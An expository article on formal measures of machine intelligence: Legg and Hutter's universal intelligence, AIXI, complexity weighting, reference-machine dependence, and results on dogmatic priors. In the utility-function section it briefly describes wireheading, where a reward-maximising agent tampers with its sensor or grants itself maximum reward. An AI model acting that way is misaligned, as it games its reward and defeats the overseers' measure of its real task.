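# Formal measures of general intelligence for artificial agents and the role of utility functions

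## Agents, environments, rewards and utility functions

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical rule that scores or ranks agents by how well they would do across many situations. An agent may be a person, an animal or a program. The best-known measure, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), averages an agent's success over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, uses the theory behind the measure as formal grounding for its account of how machines might move from human-level ability to superintelligence.

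### Why the existing tests would not do

Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test in 1905 from thirty short everyday tasks, and he scored each child against other children of the same age. The intelligence quotient, which came later, was originally a child's mental age divided by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. Psychologists have since dropped mental age and fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100, but an IQ is still a position within a group of people. Machines have no comparable group. As Legg and Hutter point out, one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the distribution shifts whenever the technology changes.

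IQ tests also rely on the assumption that someone who continues number series well can do many other things, which holds for people but can fail for programs. A program with only routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies could earn a respectable score and be almost useless at anything outside the test.

Alan Turing's 1950 test avoids defining intelligence. Judges hold typed conversations with a human and a computer, and the computer passes if they cannot reliably tell which is which. This rewards likeness to humans, including human weaknesses, so a machine is more likely to pass if it makes typing errors and hides how fast it can multiply. In one contest the judges mistook a human for a machine, and one of them explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) adds that the test works best for machines at or below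 human level. The test is little help in ranking two machines that both exceed that level, or two very simple learning programs that both fail.

Research on animals came closer to what Legg and Hutter needed. Experimenters cannot explain a task to a rat, so they reward the right behaviour with food and let the rat work out what to do. A known weakness of this method is that a poor result may mean the animal either could not solve the task or never understood it. Its advantage is that it assumes almost nothing about the subject, and Legg and Hutter applied it to machines. They also drew on psychologists' definitions to form their own working definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Making this definition precise requires defining the agent, the environment and the goal.

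### The loop, and a game with two coins

In the formal setting, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In each cycle, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent then chooses an action from a finite list. The history is the record of everything exchanged up to a given moment, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on.

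In this setting, an agent is a policy π, a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a rule μ of the same kind that gives the probability of the next observation and reward. Nothing else about either one enters the mathematics, so the policy could come from a neural network, a look-up table or a person pressing buttons. A robot's arms and cameras are part of the environment, because the agent is only the rule that chooses the actions.

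Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the result of the toss is the observation, and the reward is one dollar or zero.

Two fair coins can land in four equally likely ways, and two of those show exactly one head. Guessing "one" therefore wins half the time, and guessing "zero" or "two" wins a quarter of the time. If a correct guess pays a dollar and a wrong one pays nothing, a player who always says "one" earns an average of 50 cents a round, compared with 25 cents for a player who always says "zero" and about 33 cents for one who guesses at random.

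If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in only 32 percent. Guessing one head, the best policy with fair coins, now earns half as much as guessing two. Guessing two becomes the better policy once the chance of heads exceeds two thirds. A player who keeps count of the heads will notice the bias and change its guess. The definition includes a wide range of environments because a fixed policy can be ideal in one of them, but only an agent that learns does well in both versions of the game.

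The value of an agent in one environment is the total reward it can expect there. Over ten rounds with fair coins, "always one" has a value of $5 and "always zero" a value of $2.50. A player who always calls "two" has a 1 in 64 chance of winning three rounds in a row, but such a lucky run does not change the value of that policy. If the game never ends, the total reward grows without bound, so a definition must also cap the total or discount later rewards.

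### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to a whole history or to a state of the world, whether or not the agent is ever shown that number. A reward, by contrast, is a signal that the agent receives during the history and can react to. The sum of all rewards is itself a utility function on histories, and AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent, maximises its expected value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces this sum with a much wider class of functions of the history.

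Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, shows how much the choice of function matters. Following Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, he writes several agents in one notation in which each chooses actions by the same rule, with its own utility u(h) for a history h and its own weighting of the future:

- For a reinforcement-learning agent, u(h) is the latest reward.
- For a goal-seeking agent, u(h) is 1 at the moment it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.
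- For a prediction-seeking agent, u(h) is 1 when it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 when it does not.
- For a knowledge-seeking agent, u(h) is minus the probability that the agent's own model gave to the history, so that it prefers histories it considered unlikely.

Only the reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward channel.

The literature does not always distinguish utility functions from reward functions. *Agents and Devices* (2018), for instance, uses both terms for a rule that scores the trajectory so far. A chess example in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows why the distinction is worth keeping. A chess agent with a utility function over board positions tries to reach a winning position, while one that maximises reward tries to make its sensors report the maximum reward. The two play alike as long as winning is the only way to get that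 report, but they may behave differently if tampering with the sensor is also possible.

### Simple hypotheses and the length of programs

An average over many environments needs weights. These can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many computable environments and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and they defend this choice with a question like those on IQ tests.

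When asked what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10, on the rule that the k-th number is 2k. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its fifth value is 58. This formula is 2k plus a term, 2(k−1)(k−2)(k−3)(k−4), that equals zero at the first four positions and 48 at the fifth. Changing the leading 2 in that term can make the fifth value any number. People answer 10 because they prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits (Occam's razor), and 10 is the answer marked correct on a test.

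Expressing this preference mathematically requires a measure of simplicity. One such measure is Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A long string of coin flips almost always has a high K because no program that produces it is much shorter than the string itself.

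A complexity of K has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit of program halves the weight. If the shortest program for the even numbers took 20 bits and the shortest for the long formula took 50, the even numbers would have 2³⁰, or about a billion, times as much weight as the formula.

Program length depends on the computer that runs the program, called the reference machine. This can be any universal computer, meaning one that can simulate every other. Changing the reference machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, whatever the object. That number is the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for reasonable machines, but it may not be for an odd one. For example, a computer with the long formula built in as a single short instruction could well rank 58 ahead of 10. No program can compute K in general, so anyone who uses it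 in practice has to approximate it.

Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, multiplies the agent's value in each allowed environment by that environment's weight and adds up the results. Some readers object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the measure a conscientious effort but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motivation for it.

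### Four places for the goal

The working definition refers to achieving goals but does not specify whose goals they are. A goal can be represented by a reward signal in the environment, the agent's own utility function, or a utility function that an assessor applies from outside. A definition of intelligence can also omit goals altogether. The choice among these four options changes the scores even in a simple case, such as a player who says "zero" in every round of the Two Coins Game with fair coins.

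This player does badly if the goal is part of the environment, because it collects 25 cents a round when it could collect 50. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) put the goal in the environment after ruling out two alternatives. Building a goal into the agent would limit each agent to a single goal, and telling the agent its goal in words would presuppose language, which even a clever dog lacks. A reward channel requires almost no assumptions and lets the tester set any task by specifying only the environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that reward is strictly an interpretation of the state of the world, and that a universe does not itself define rewards for particular agents. The most accurate framework would therefore place a separate goal system between the agent and the environment. They included the goal system in the environment because that was simpler,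 and because an agent with full control of its own reward could award itself the maximum.

Suppose instead that the player wants to lose. It then succeeds by its own utility function in three rounds out of four, and no policy can do better. Advocates of placing the goal in the agent have higher-stakes cases like this in mind. *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals*, an online essay, says it would be fallacious to call a machine that cares only about making paperclips stupid because it produces few staples. A reward-based score similarly underrates any capable agent that pursues something other than reward.

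But goals differ in how hard they are to reach. A stone credited with the goal of lying still gets a perfect score. According to a reply to the same essay, any consistent behaviour maximises some utility function. If so, an assessor who chooses the agent's goal after watching it can make anything look highly intelligent. The assessor must either read the goal off the agent's design or infer it under some constraint. *Agents and Devices* infers it by starting from a mixture over many possible goals and computing how probable it is that the observed behaviour came from an agent pursuing one of them.

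An assessor can also ignore the agent's goals and the environment's rewards. Someone who cares only about correct calls of double tails would give our player the highest possible score, because a player who says "zero" every time never misses one. This score measures usefulness for the assessor's purpose, which may be all a buyer needs to know, but a single purpose is a narrow basis for measuring intelligence. The natural remedy is to use many purposes. *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, suggests averaging over utility functions weighted by their simplicity, and a reply quotes a definition by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that scores an agent relative to a distribution over goals as well as environments.

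Such an average can fail to distinguish capable agents from incompetent ones if the agent isn't told which utility function it is scored on. For every utility function u with values between 0 and 1, the function 1 − u is about as simple, and any policy's expected scores on the two add up to 1. To the extent that the average weights u and 1 − u equally, the pair therefore contributes the same amount to every agent's score.

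The remaining option is to leave goals out of the definition. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) claims to measure the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any. Other proposals measure how well a system predicts, or how many outcomes it can bring about. Counting outcomes gives an odd result for the Two Coins Game. Guesses don't affect how the coins fall, so all players have the same influence over them and tie.

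Legg and Hutter considered intelligence without an objective and set it aside, arguing that it would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That seems too hasty, since one can observe good predictions without knowing what they are for. But a definition that never mentions a goal may still contain one. The prediction-seeking agent in Hibbard's list has an ordinary utility function, and scoring every system by its predictions could amount to assigning them all the same goal.

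## How Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence

### From the working definition to a formula

To turn "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a number, Legg and Hutter need a measure of success in one environment, a precise set of environments, and a rule for combining the results.

Legg and Hutter measure an agent's success by its value, V(π, μ), which is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. Rewards are never negative, and they admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so every value is between 0 and 1 however long the interaction lasts.

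The set of environments, E, contains every environment with this cap whose probabilities a program can calculate. A suitably scaled version of the Two Coins Game belongs to E because a very short program can calculate the odds, even though no program can predict the tosses. The goal has no symbol of its own because it is part of the environment, μ, so the same maze with the cheese moved to another corner counts as a different environment.

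Legg and Hutter combine the values using the weights 2⁻ᴷ, where K is an environment's Kolmogorov complexity. This measure applies to strings, but an environment is a rule for producing probabilities, so they first put all the environments into one numbered list. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that prints μ's number in the list. One can think of it as the length of the shortest program that simulates the environment. On the kind of reference machine they use, no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so the weights add up to no more than 1.

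The universal intelligence of an agent, written with a capital upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in E.

Since the weights total at most 1 and no value exceeds 1, the score also lies between 0 and 1. The formula has no term for memory, planning, language or speed of thought. Any of these can raise the score, but only by helping the agent get more reward.

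### A toy version with three environments

Suppose E contained just three environments, in each of which the agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down". The first rewards "up" and has a complexity of 2 bits, the second rewards alternating between them and has 3 bits, and the third rewards "down" and has 4 bits. Real programs would be far longer, but small numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

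| Agent | Value where "up" pays (weight 1/4) | Value where alternating pays (weight 1/8) | Value where "down" pays (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learner | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3375 |
| Always "up" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always "down" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0625 |

The learner's score is 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.7 × 1/8 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.3375. It misses some reward in every environment while it learns which actions are rewarded. "Always down" gets the full reward in the third environment, but this adds only 1/16 to its score, and the learner's score is more than five times as high.

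"Always up" scores four times as much as "always down", although the policies are mirror images. They score differently only because the reference machine in this example has a shorter program for the environment that rewards "up". If the program lengths were swapped, the two constant policies would swap scores, and the learner would still get 0.3375.

No agent can reach the apparent maximum score of 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 0.4375. An agent must start with "up" to collect all the reward in the first environment, but with "down" to do so in the third. Since it doesn't know which environment it is in, it risks losing reward whichever action it chooses.

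### Complexity, not difficulty

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want agents to gain, on average, from betting on simple explanations. They use a game to illustrate why an average is needed. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player receives the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note any sensible player says "yes", but this time the questioner will shoot a player who does. A player who was not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive.

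The dim player is the better agent if judged by this game alone. But the weighted sum also includes a simpler game in which "yes" always wins the note. A program for the lethal version has to specify the exception as well as the rule. If that takes ten more bits, the lethal version has 1/1,024 of the weight of the simpler one.

Legg and Hutter distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty in response to the idea of weighting environments by difficulty. That weighting may seem more natural, especially since some psychologists describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult when its simplest good solution is complex. They give the example of an environment that has a rich and intricate structure but gives the full reward whatever the agent does. This environment is very complex but extremely easy, because an agent that does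 nothing is already optimal.

Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about how the world works, and a new agent can't know that most of the environment's structure has no effect on its reward. A measure that rewards the use of Occam's razor must therefore weight each environment by the complexity of the environment itself. The environment that always gives full reward does no harm under this scheme, because it has a small weight and adds the same amount to every agent's score.

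A complex environment may be easy or difficult, but a simple one is never very difficult in Legg and Hutter's sense. If a short program simulates an environment, then a slightly longer program can act well in it, given unlimited running time, by simulating the possible futures and choosing the best. The environments with the largest weights therefore all have fairly simple good policies, although an agent still has to discover which policy fits.

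### From random play to planning ahead

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose order seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. It exploits no regularity, however plain, and collects only the reward it gets by chance or that an environment gives regardless of what the agent does. An agent that set out to avoid reward would score lower still. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that getting the lowest possible score is as hard as getting the highest, because a reward maximiser that reads each reward r as 1 − r becomes a reward minimiser.

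Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also ranks very low. It has a high value in the chess environment, but that environment has a tiny weight because the rules of chess take many bits to describe. In other environments, Deep Blue fails to exploit even trivial patterns. Legg and Hutter rank it below a basic learner that keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action after each observation. This learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise.

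Legg and Hutter show an obvious weakness of the basic learner with an environment that rewards alternation. The agent chooses "up" or "down" and its observations are blank. In cycle k it receives a reward of 2⁻ᵏ if its last two actions were different, and 0 otherwise. The agent must act twice before it can be rewarded, so the first possible reward is 1/8, in cycle 3. An agent that always alternates receives 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 + …, for a total of 1/4. A random agent switches half the time and receives 1/8 on average, and an agent that never switches receives 0.

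Even perfect play has a value of only 1/4 in this environment, so the environment can add at most a quarter of its weight to a score. An environment that offers little reward therefore counts for less in the comparison, as if its program were longer. Here the effect is the same as adding two bits to the program.

The basic learner can't discover the trick, because its table doesn't record what it did in the previous cycle. Legg and Hutter's next agent keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, and it learns to alternate. It still fails in a second environment, a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in cycle k earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but an agent at the top always slides down in the next cycle and earns 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. Over two cycles, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays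 at the bottom, apart from the occasional random climb, because resting earns more than climbing in that cycle. The next agent adds up its estimates for the next two rewards, so it climbs.

The ranking so far rests on an informal argument. Legg and Hutter write that the basic learner beats the random agent in "almost all" environments and that the agent with more history does better "in general", but they prove neither claim. There are exceptions. In the alternation environment, suppose that switching from "up" to "down" has just brought the basic learner a reward. Its table records the reward under "down", so the learner keeps choosing "down" and from then on has a lower expected reward than an agent that tosses a coin. A longer memory can also slow learning in the simplest environments, which have the most weight, because the table needs a separate entry for every combination of recent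 events. The overall order is still plausible, but proving it would require adding up the gains and losses across all of E.

Legg and Hutter concede that more complex agents are usually hard to rank theoretically. They also leave open how humans would score. People would spot the patterns in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for data from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might compare well with people on this scale.

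### AIXI as the maximum

The top of the scale does have a proof, and it is short. In their 2006 paper Legg and Hutter show that the weighted sum of values equals the value in a single blended environment, ξ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) = V(π, ξ), where ξ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ.

One can picture ξ as a lottery over environments. Each environment is drawn with a probability equal to its weight, and the agent must act in it without being told which one it is. (If the weights add up to less than 1, the remaining probability is the chance that no environment is drawn and the agent gets nothing.) The agent's expected payoff is the average of its values over the possible draws, which is Υ. An agent with the highest possible score therefore does as well on average in this lottery as any agent could.

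AIXI is by definition the agent that maximizes universal intelligence. In every cycle, it adjusts each environment's original weight by how well that environment predicted the history so far, works through every possible continuation, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

The three toy environments illustrate the procedure. Suppose that the reward in each shrinks slightly with every cycle, and that the alternation environment can't reward the first action. The ideal agent starts with "up", which is rewarded in the environment with the largest weight. If it receives a reward, it has identified the environment and keeps choosing "up". If not, the environments that reward alternating and "down" remain, with weights of 1/8 and 1/16. The agent then chooses "down", which is rewarded in both and so doesn't distinguish them. On the third move it returns to "up", because alternation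 is twice as probable, and the result shows which environment it is in. This agent collects every available reward in the two simpler environments and misses two rewards in the third.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls AIXI's top ranking unsurprising, because Υ is defined as value in the mixture, which AIXI maximizes. The ranking is therefore not independent evidence that Υ captures intelligence, or that AIXI is intelligent in any sense beyond scoring highest on Υ.

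The measure's history explains its close fit with AIXI. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, together with what he called an intelligence order relation, under which one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward in the mixture is at least as high in every cycle and after every possible history. AIXI ranks first because it is defined to maximize this expected reward. Hutter wrote that he believed the relation to be a reliable order of intelligence but had no proof. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his 2007 restatement, still presents AIXI's universal optimality as something he expects.

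The order relation leaves many pairs of agents unranked, since each may do better than the other after some histories. Υ depends only on the expected reward at the start, so every agent gets a number and any two can be compared. Legg and Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), a two-page conference paper, contains the informal definition and a short description of the measure. The definition there uses "general ability" where the later version has "ability". An eight-page paper followed in 2006, and the full treatment in 2007.

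In his 2000 report, Hutter also explains why he did not require an agent to come close to the best possible result in every environment. He describes two environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 in every later cycle, or to "hell", with a reward of 0. The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. Whichever action an agent takes first, it ends up in hell in one of the two environments, and nothing it learns afterward can get it out.

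Legg and Hutter nevertheless support the measure with further results about AIXI. They write that it converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can do so, and their 2006 paper adds that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that these results provide much weaker support than they appear to. They prove that every policy, including one that does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Whenever two policies first choose different actions, some computable environment rewards one of them forever and gives the other nothing, so neither can dominate. They add that the convergence theorem doesn't apply to the full class of computable environments, and that AIXI fails to become optimal in some of them even in the long run. AIXI still has the maximal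 score on the measure, but only relative to the chosen reference machine.

A better reason to take high scores seriously is that any agent whose total comes close to the maximum must do well in most of the environments with large weights, whether or not it resembles AIXI. On a reasonable reference machine, these environments include a wide variety of simple tasks, and an agent that could learn all of them would be useful even if we didn't call it intelligent.

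### Free lunches, look-up tables and the Chinese room

Legg and Hutter report that the two most common reactions to their work were that it is obviously wrong and that everybody already knows it. Those who called it wrong could not explain where the error was. Legg and Hutter concede that the formula follows fairly directly from reinforcement learning combined with Occam's razor and complexity theory, but they claim as their own contribution the argument that the result deserves to be called intelligence. More specific objections came from mathematics and philosophy.

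The mathematical objection rests on Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which states that all search methods perform equally well on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Some critics concluded that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer this objection by pointing out that their weights are not equal. If every possible continuation had equal weight, an agent rewarded ten times in a row for "up" would learn nothing about the eleventh reward. With weights of 2⁻ᴷ, programs that continue the pattern tend to outweigh programs that break it, so the agent can learn from experience. However, this answer depends on the weights, and it is no reason to accept them for someone who doubts that simple environments deserve more weight.

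AIXI is not computable, and Legg and Hutter left open whether another theorem of this kind might limit the scores of computable agents. They speculated that if feasible machines had such a limit and humans exceeded it, human thought would have to contain something incomputable. Although no computable agent equals AIXI's score, Leike and Hutter showed eight years later that some come arbitrarily close, so computability alone imposes no lower limit on scores than AIXI's.

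Leike and Hutter's proof uses an agent with a finite table that lists what AIXI would do after each possible history in the first k cycles. After that, the agent repeats one fixed action forever. A finite table is always computable, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. Their version of the measure discounts later rewards, so for a large enough k the remaining cycles hardly affect the score. The argument also works for the 2007 version, because AIXI's expected rewards have a finite sum there too, so the part of the sum after cycle k shrinks towards zero as k grows.

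This agent closely resembles one that the philosopher Ned Block had used against behavioural tests of intelligence. Block imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up each answer in an enormous table, and he argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the same case applies to their measure, but if a machine succeeds in a huge range of environments, it makes no difference to them whether it uses a clever algorithm or "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers".

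That is a consistent position for anyone who defines intelligence by performance, and the table would be impractically large. If the environment can send four different signals, a table for 100 cycles needs more than 10⁶⁰ entries. But Leike and Hutter's construction shows more starkly than Legg and Hutter's reply that an agent can score very close to the maximum and yet stop learning altogether after cycle k. Anyone who thinks that intelligence includes a lasting capacity to learn will count this against the measure. A defender can answer that the table only stores the results of AIXI's calculations, so the intelligence went into making it, but Υ scores only the table.

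John Searle uses his Chinese room thought experiment to raise a similar doubt about understanding. A person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that a system can appear intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that if understanding affects performance in some well-defined environment, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers all such environments. If it makes no difference in any of them, they consider it of no practical importance. They apply the same argument to consciousness, emotion and free will, and expect that creativity, suitably defined, helps an agent adapt.

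The dilemma answers the objection that the measure overlooks some useful capacity. It doesn't answer Searle, who grants that a machine could perform well but denies that performance is enough for understanding. Legg and Hutter set the question of understanding aside because they aim to build powerful and flexible machines.

### A definition that no one can compute

No program can compute Υ exactly, because none can compute K for every environment. AIXI has the same problem, and even if K were known, its search through all possible futures would be impractically slow. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm, since it is only limit-computable. A program can print a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that eventually settles on the right one, but nobody watching can be sure that it has settled.

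Legg and Hutter accept this because they separate the definition of intelligence from tests for it, and they compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. An infinite sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if it has no significant regularity that a program could detect. Nobody can check for every regularity, so in practice people run a sequence through a limited set of statistical tests. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be a mistake, because someone could then design a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. In the same way, defining intelligence by a fixed list of tasks would encourage people to build machines for only those tasks. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the definition as strong and clean as possible and look for better ways to approximate it.

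Testing an agent in only some environments still gives a guaranteed minimum for its score. If an environment can be written as an n-bit program for the reference machine, its complexity is at most about n, so its weight has a known minimum. Since no value is negative, the minimum score is the sum of the weighted results from the tested environments. An upper limit is harder to obtain because the untested environments could add anything from nothing to all of the remaining weight. Two agents with similar results may therefore change rank as testing continues.

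## Which environments count and how they are weighted

Universal intelligence weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. K depends on the reference machine, which Legg and Hutter don't specify. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) points out that because the weights add up to a finite number, all but an arbitrarily small part of an agent's score comes from a finite number of environments. A lucky first move in one of these can add more to the score than good play in a great many complex ones.

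Hibbard would have preferred to give complex environments more weight. He argues that Occam's razor applies to answers, whereas the programs in this measure are questions, and longer programs are harder questions. He kept this argument in the two-page version he published in 2009, although his reviewers had discouraged it. But he concedes that if the collection of environments is infinite, the weights must approach zero as complexity grows.

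### Equal weights make all agents equal

Equal weights are possible if the number of environments is finite. Hibbard takes this case seriously because physicists estimate that the universe holds at most 10⁹⁰ bits. He models an environment as a finite-state machine, which is a table that lists the next state, the observation and the reward for every combination of a state and an action. His no-free-lunch result has three conditions:

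- No machine ever returns to a state it has already been in.
- All machines with the same number of states have the same weight and weight rewards over time in the same way.
- The number of steps that count towards the score is no greater than the number of states.

Every agent then has the same score, which is the plain average of the possible rewards.

Suppose an environment runs for two steps, and at each step the agent chooses between two actions and receives a reward of 0 or 1. Ignoring observations, each such environment is a table of four rewards, one for each action at each step, so there are 16 possible environments. If all 16 count equally, any first action earns a reward of 1 in half of them. The agent learns nothing from the first reward about the rewards at the second step, so its second action also earns 1 half the time, and a clever agent averages 0.5 per step, the same as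 a random one.

For the general proof, Hibbard pairs each machine with another that differs only in the reward for one action in one state. The two machines behave identically until the agent reaches that state, and the agent can't return to use what it learns there. If states could recur, an agent could remember which action was rewarded and repeat it, and agents would get different scores.

Hibbard admits that the ban on recurring states looks artificial, but he argues that the physical universe satisfies it because of the second law of thermodynamics. People learn even though states never recur, because they recognise situations that resemble earlier ones. This only helps if similar situations tend to have similar outcomes, and equal weighting removes that tendency. Weights that favour short programs can restore it, but this does not settle which programs count as short.

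### The toy example on another machine

In the toy example with three environments, the learner came first and "always down" came last. Suppose we measure program length on a different machine, where the environment that rewards "down" has a complexity of 1 bit and the other two have 6 bits each. The weight for "up" then falls from 1/4 to 1/64, the weight for the alternating environment falls from 1/8 to 1/64, and the weight for "down" rises from 1/16 to 1/2.

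| Agent | Score on the first machine | Score on the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| A learner | 0.3375 | 0.4234 |
| Always "up" | 0.25 | 0.0156 |
| Always "down" | 0.0625 | 0.5 |

The agents behave exactly as before, but the learner now loses to a policy that ignores everything it observes.

This reversal is consistent with the fixed limit on how much changing the machine can alter K. No complexity here changes by more than 4 bits, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. The weight of the "up" environment falls by a factor of 16 and that of the "down" environment rises by a factor of 8, so their relative weight shifts by a factor of 128.

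A limit of c bits allows the relative weight of two environments to shift by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) derives the same factor for predictors trained on data from one machine and tested on data from another. Its performance guarantee keeps its form, but the constants may be large because they grow exponentially with the length of the program that translates between the machines. Even a 100-bit translator, which would be remarkably short, allows a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

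### One environment can decide the score

Hibbard proves that the reversal in the toy example can occur in the full measure. For any environment μ in E and any positive number ε, however small, there is a reference machine on which every agent π has a score in this range:

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε.

The construction modifies an ordinary universal machine so that the one-bit program "1" runs μ, which gives μ a weight of 1/2. Every other program must be preceded by a long row of zeros, and each zero halves its weight. If ε is 0.001, eleven zeros are enough, and they limit the combined weight of all the ordinary programs to 1/2,048.

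The machine is still universal because it can run every program the original machine can. Yet an agent gets a higher score than another whenever its value in μ is at least 0.002 higher, even if the other agent does better in every other environment. If μ is the Two Coins Game, universal intelligence measures little besides how well an agent guesses coins.

Legg and Hutter had warned that the choice of machine can affect the relative intelligence of agents. Hibbard's result shows that their measure needs some restriction on the machine for its scores to be meaningful.

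### How a bad prior can mislead AIXI

Leike and Hutter extend the problem from the measure to AIXI, which takes the same weights for its prior, or initial degrees of belief. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, and that the agent discounts later rewards so that their total weight is finite. Their class of environments is slightly wider than Legg and Hutter's and includes ones that may stop. A universal prior gives every environment in this class a positive weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Blending any such prior with extra weight on a single environment gives another universal prior.

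They use this freedom to build what they call a dogmatic prior. They choose any computable policy π, the dogma, and a small threshold ε. About half the weight goes to a new environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, it goes to hell, a state where the reward is 0 forever. The original mixture keeps a weight of ε/2.

The theorem covers every history in which the agent has followed π so far and the expected value of continuing to follow it, under the original mixture, is above ε. In these histories, π's next action is the only optimal one for an agent with the dogmatic prior. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that deviating leads to hell, so the expected value of deviating is at most 0.0099. The agent expects more than 0.01 from following π, so it never deviates.

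Suppose the dogma in the Two Coins Game is to guess "one", and each coin lands heads 80 percent of the time. AIXI sees two heads in 64 percent of rounds and learns to predict the tosses correctly. But it keeps guessing "one" and winning 32 percent of the time, because it still believes that it would lose all its future rewards if it guessed "two" even once. The evidence can't change this belief, because the hell environment and the original mixture make identical predictions as long as the agent never guesses "two".

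A program that only predicts does not have this problem. Solomonoff induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method, predicts the next symbol of a sequence by weighting all computable explanations by program length. If a program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity, so changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. The predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

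Leike and Hutter derive three consequences for Υ. Each holds for every ε above zero:

- For any reference machine, there is a second prior whose AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score on the first machine.
- For any AIXI, there is a prior under which it scores at most ε although the best agent scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, there is a prior under which it scores within ε of the maximum. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

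The dogmatic prior behind the third result leaves the rewards for the favoured policy, doing nothing, unchanged and drastically lowers the rewards for its rivals. A different prior could raise the policy's score close to 1 by giving nearly all the weight to an environment that gives full reward for following it.

Agents can even tie exactly if only a fixed number of steps, m, counts. Leike and Hutter build a machine for two actions in which every program begins with m extra bits, one for each step, that determine whether the agent's action is flipped. All patterns of flips have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference on average and every policy is optimal. This version of the measure sums over programs instead of environments, and Hibbard had predicted a tie of this kind for it. Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits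 and it has to be rebuilt for a larger m.

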